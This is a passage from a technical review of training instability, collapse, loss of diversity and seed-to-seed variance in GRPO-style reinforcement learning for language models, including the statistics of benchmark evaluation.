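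Zhou and colleagues point out that a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. A more serious problem is that the condition fails for hard prompts. It requires a large gradient when the shortfall is large, but prompts that the model almost never solves have a large shortfall and almost no gradient. In the one-parameter model, the squared gradient is p²(1 − p)² and the shortfall is 1 − p, so α can be at most p²(1 − p)/2. This limit is 0.023 at p = 0.25 but only 0.00005 at p = 0.01, which makes the floor about 470 times higher.

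### Why larger batches learned more slowly in *Two Clocks*

Li, Quan and colleagues used the batch comparison described earlier to study progress and failure separately, counting completions for both.

Under the square-root rule, the learning rate grows as √N with batch size N, and Adam's divisor shrinks as 1/√N, so the component of each step along the gradient grows in proportion to N. A fixed budget of completions allows a number of steps proportional to 1/N, so the total distance along the gradient is the same for every batch size.

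The gain differs because the loss from curvature grows with the square of the step. The part of this loss along the gradient is proportional to N² per step, and so to N per completion, while the loss from noise per completion doesn't depend on N. Training with larger batches was therefore slower because the steps were too long for the curvature, even though the gradients were less noisy.

Clipping affects large batches more, but it doesn't explain the slowdown on its own. When each batch was used for a single update, where clipping can't act, the batch of 4,096 still needed 20% to 45% more completions than the batch of 512 to reach the same accuracy. With eight updates per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model needed twice as many completions with the larger batch, although this comparison used only one seed.

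### When the runs failed

To study training failure, Li, Quan and colleagues turned off clipping. They counted a run as failed when its accuracy fell below half of its best value or its gradient norm stayed far above its early level. In one comparison, training with a batch size of 512 failed after 648 updates and training with a batch size of 4,096 failed after 56 to 80, but both used between 30,000 and 50,000 completions before failing.

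Three possible causes of failure imply different relations between N, the learning rate η and the number of completions before failure.

| Cause of failure | Completions before failure, proportional to |
|---|---|
| Steady drift along the gradient | √N / η |
| Random walk due to gradient noise | N / η² |
| Movement that depends only on the learning rate | 1 / η |

The drift and random-walk laws differ because steady drift adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise adds up only with the square root of that number. Across 21 unclipped runs, 18 of which failed, the fitted exponent of the learning rate was between 0.64 and 0.72, much closer to the drift law's 1 than to the random-walk law's 2. Of the three laws, only the drift law was statistically compatible with the data, and 14 of the 18 failures came within a factor of 1.5 of its prediction.

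The drift law also implies that, at a fixed learning rate, a run with a larger batch fails after fewer updates, even though its gradients are less noisy. It implies that noise postpones failure because its constant is Dσ/‖g‖, where D is the distance at which a run fails and σ² is the variance of one completion's gradient. More noise enlarges Adam's divisor, which slows the drift and the progress by the same factor. If we ignore the losses from noise and curvature, the total progress before failure is D‖g‖, whatever the noise or the learning rate.

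The individual failure points varied widely around the fitted law. In two runs that differed only in seed, the gradient norms blew up after 23,000 and 101,000 completions. In another pair, one run broke down after about 33,000 completions and the other was still stable at 147,000. Chance clearly affects when a run fails, even if steady drift explains the average. The test rules out only an ordinary random walk, so occasional, extremely noisy updates could still be causing failures.

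With clipping, training lasted about twice as long for the small batch and about four times as long for the large batch. The large batch's clipped tokens were 0.5% of the total, but the norm of their gradient was 50% to 70% of the full gradient's norm. Clipping biases the estimate and discards signal, yet it made training more stable. When Li, Quan and colleagues widened the clipping range for the large batch, the model learned faster at first, but its accuracy later declined and one of two runs collapsed.

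One recommendation is to start with a small batch and switch to a larger one before the predicted failure point. Runs that switched from a batch size of 512 to 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 completions did nearly as well as runs at the best fixed batch size, 1,536.

### Drift caused by stale completions

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, also attribute collapse to drift. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates the trainer made between each time its weights were copied to the sampler. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number of updates. In the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate.

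In their explanation, the bias from stale completions grows after each copy and resets at the next. If the bias pushes the model further in the direction it has just moved, the movement can sustain itself from one cycle to the next. In their theoretical model, this requires the bias to be strong enough relative to the gradient noise, so less noise makes the movement easier to sustain. They prove a bound on the size of the bias but have to assume that it reinforces the movement.

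The timing law is a reason to distrust short stability tests. If a run collapses after 300 updates, halving the learning rate might only delay the collapse to update 600. A 500-update test would end before then, so the lower rate would appear to have prevented the collapse.

### Collapse without verified answers

Some researchers train models without an answer key by rewarding completions that agree with the majority answer. This often helps at first, but the model may eventually give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this happens with many training problems but not with few.

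In Ding's model, training makes each problem's current majority answer more likely. The problems also share a parameter that shifts all their answers the same way, such as toward a particular number. As the number of problems grows, training uses each one less often, so its majority answer gains probability more slowly. The shared parameter gets a signal from every problem, so it doesn't slow down. Above a critical number of problems, the shared shift overrides the individual answers before they have settled.

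Gradient noise causes the initial shift, but the critical number of problems depends only logarithmically on the size of that shift. For example, making the batch 100 times larger reduces an initial shift of 0.01 to 0.001, but raises the critical number by only 50%. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse completely.

This kind of collapse requires a reward that depends on which answers the model itself favors. With a correct answer key, samples that agree on a wrong answer earn no reward. The result may be more relevant to model-based judges, which can reward the same phrase on every prompt.

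### Evidence that noise does cause collapse

*Stable Asynchrony* gives the most detailed account of a collapse caused by noise. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on MATH with completions that were 10 updates old, using importance weights to correct for their age. The effective sample size fell until a few completions dominated each update. The model then moved sharply away from the one that had generated the completions, and its reward and test accuracy dropped. However, the weights varied so much because the two models differed, so the noise came from this mismatch and was not an independent cause.

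*Beyond Precision* (2026) also attributes training instability to a gradient increasingly dominated by noise. In its runs, the mismatch between trainer and sampler grew at around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed, and smaller updates suppressed the mismatch. But a lower learning rate reduces the effects of drift, staleness and noise together, so we can't tell from its success which of them caused the instability.

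Improving the baseline is a cleaner test of whether less noise makes training more reliable, because it reduces noise without changing the expected on-policy gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues found that their token-level baseline reduced the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler and kept training stable for longer. Training was also more stable than with truncated or masked importance weights, which target that mismatch directly.

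This result is hard to reconcile with the drift law, under which less noise should bring failure sooner at the same learning rate. Varying only baseline quality in unclipped runs with several seeds could settle the disagreement. A better baseline should delay failure if noise is the cause, but bring it on after fewer completions if steady drift is the cause.

Evidence from repeated self-training gives less support to the view that reducing gradient noise makes training more reliable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) replaced REINFORCE with GRPO in a chain of ten training rounds and repeated the chain with five seeds. It attributes GRPO's benefit to keeping more progress from one round to the next, not to steadier training within a round.

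### Noise and the loss of diversity

Many failed runs end with the model writing nearly the same text every time, and gradient noise alone can cause this. Suppose a model has two equally good methods and every answer earns a reward of 1. The true gradient is zero, but without a baseline, each update makes the sampled method more likely. The probabilities drift at random and change more slowly when one method dominates, so the model spends most of its time in a state where it uses one of them almost exclusively. Subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero, which stops the drift.

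*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that such accumulated variance is one of the main reasons diversity falls. In its experiments, baselines consistently slowed the loss of diversity, although the runs eventually reached similar rewards on the training set.

But diversity can also disappear without any noise. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer otherwise. The exact gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 for the first correct answer and 0.05 for the second. The more common answer gains faster, so its lead grows with every step. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of diversity to the objective and proposes dividing the reward for each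 outcome by that outcome's probability. In the example, this would leave the gradient for the common correct answer at 0.2 and raise the gradient for the rarer one to 0.8, so the rarer answer would catch up.

Practical advice also focuses on causes other than gradient noise. *What Broke & Why* says that runs most often fail by collapsing into narrow, repetitive behaviour. It attributes this to clipping that limits increases in probability, groups in which every reward is the same, and a learning rate that stays constant while diversity falls. For the last problem, which typically appears between steps 80 and 200, it recommends gradually lowering the learning rate.

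There is limited evidence that noise is a separate cause of training collapse. The evidence is strongest when importance weights let a few completions dominate an update. In ordinary GRPO with fresh completions, the results are explained more by steps that are too large and by updates that consistently move the model in a harmful direction.

### How closely repeated runs agree

Two runs that start from the same checkpoint and use exact gradients produce the same model, apart from rounding error. Runs with different seeds differ because they sample different prompts and completions, so less gradient noise should make them more alike. The size of this effect depends on how training amplifies small differences.

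Several recent papers measured how much results vary between seeds. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) trained 84 pairs of runs, with the two runs in each pair differing only in their seed. They differed by 0.90 percentage points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.80 points for a single run. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average score on six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

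*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 with 32 billion. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to locate items on a computer screen. Its three runs ended within 0.4 to 0.9 points of each other, depending on the test. These differences came from training alone, because the tests used no random sampling.

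The starting checkpoint may matter as much as batch size. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same GRPO settings to two versions of a model that reads images, and the standard deviation across three runs was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning also varies from run to run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), differences between three fine-tuning runs were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe.

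Zhou and colleagues' experiments provide weak evidence that less noise makes runs agree more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH once for each combination of six group sizes, from 4 to 128, and three budgets.

| Completions per update | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9%, 78.2% |
| 2,048 | 77.3% | 76.7%, 78.2% |
| 4,096 | 77.1% | 76.7%, 77.6% |

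Quadrupling the budget divides the MSE by four at each group size. Average accuracy hardly changed, but its range across group sizes shrank from 3.3 points to 0.8. Part of the range may reflect real differences between group sizes, and 18 single runs can't establish a pattern. On GSM8K, with five models trained for each group size, most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

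Their theory predicts a similar effect. If the learning rate falls as 1/n and the objective meets stronger assumptions, n times the shortfall approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The weights are proportional to the noise covariance, so halving the covariance would halve both the average shortfall and its standard deviation between runs.

However, larger batches may not have this effect if developers also raise the learning rate. In the analysis by Li, Quan and colleagues, the square-root rule keeps the random movement accumulated per completion the same for every batch size.

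### Noise in the evaluation

Even a single model's score varies between runs of the same test. If the model solves half the problems, the standard error on a 30-problem test with one attempt per problem is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. Each correct answer adds 3.3 points.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) divides the gap between measured and true performance into a part due to the choice of problems and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. More attempts per problem reduce only the second part, just as larger groups don't reduce the error in a gradient estimate that comes from the choice of prompts. The table assumes 30 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

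| Attempts per problem | Standard error from problems | Standard error from answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 8 | 5.3 points | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 32 | 5.3 points | 1.3 points | 5.4 points |

Comparing two models on the same problems cancels part of the first error, but the models' random answers remain independent. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% for one unchanged model that took the 2024 AIME three times, with eight attempts per problem. This 4.6-point range, which comes from the random answers alone, is about what the table implies for three repetitions. When each run's scores were averaged over four tests, the range was only 1.3 points.

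In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. But if a model answers 30 fixed problems independently, its score can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small tests. They also found that changing the hardware could move a model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

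When several 1.5-billion-parameter models were retested under the same conditions, their gains on the 2024 AIME from reinforcement learning were within the variation in the starting model's scores. These models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The gains were larger when reinforcement learning started from base models.

### Whether a reported gain is real

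Repeating the evaluation makes the score of one trained model more precise, but it can't show whether another training run would give the same result. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) therefore varied the training and evaluation seeds separately, and found that both had small effects compared with the differences between methods.

Other gains disappear when training is repeated with different seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a version that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. In the main run, the new method raised AIME accuracy with one attempt per problem from 7.6% to 8.6%. With two other seeds, it scored 0.1 and 0.5 points below GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, it beat GRPO by 2.3 to 4.4 points in all three runs.

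Small tests and single runs also weaken the evidence for learning rates based on the signal-to-noise ratio. Huang and colleagues' method beat GRPO by at most four problems on the AIME, AMC and MATH tests, and they reported no error bars.

Three seeds are enough to detect only large gains. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reported gains over DAPO of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points in three pairs of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 1.64 to 4.65 points, so an average gain of one point with the same spread would have been indistinguishable from zero.

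If the standard deviation between runs is 0.80 points, it takes about 11 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.45 points, it takes about five runs of each.
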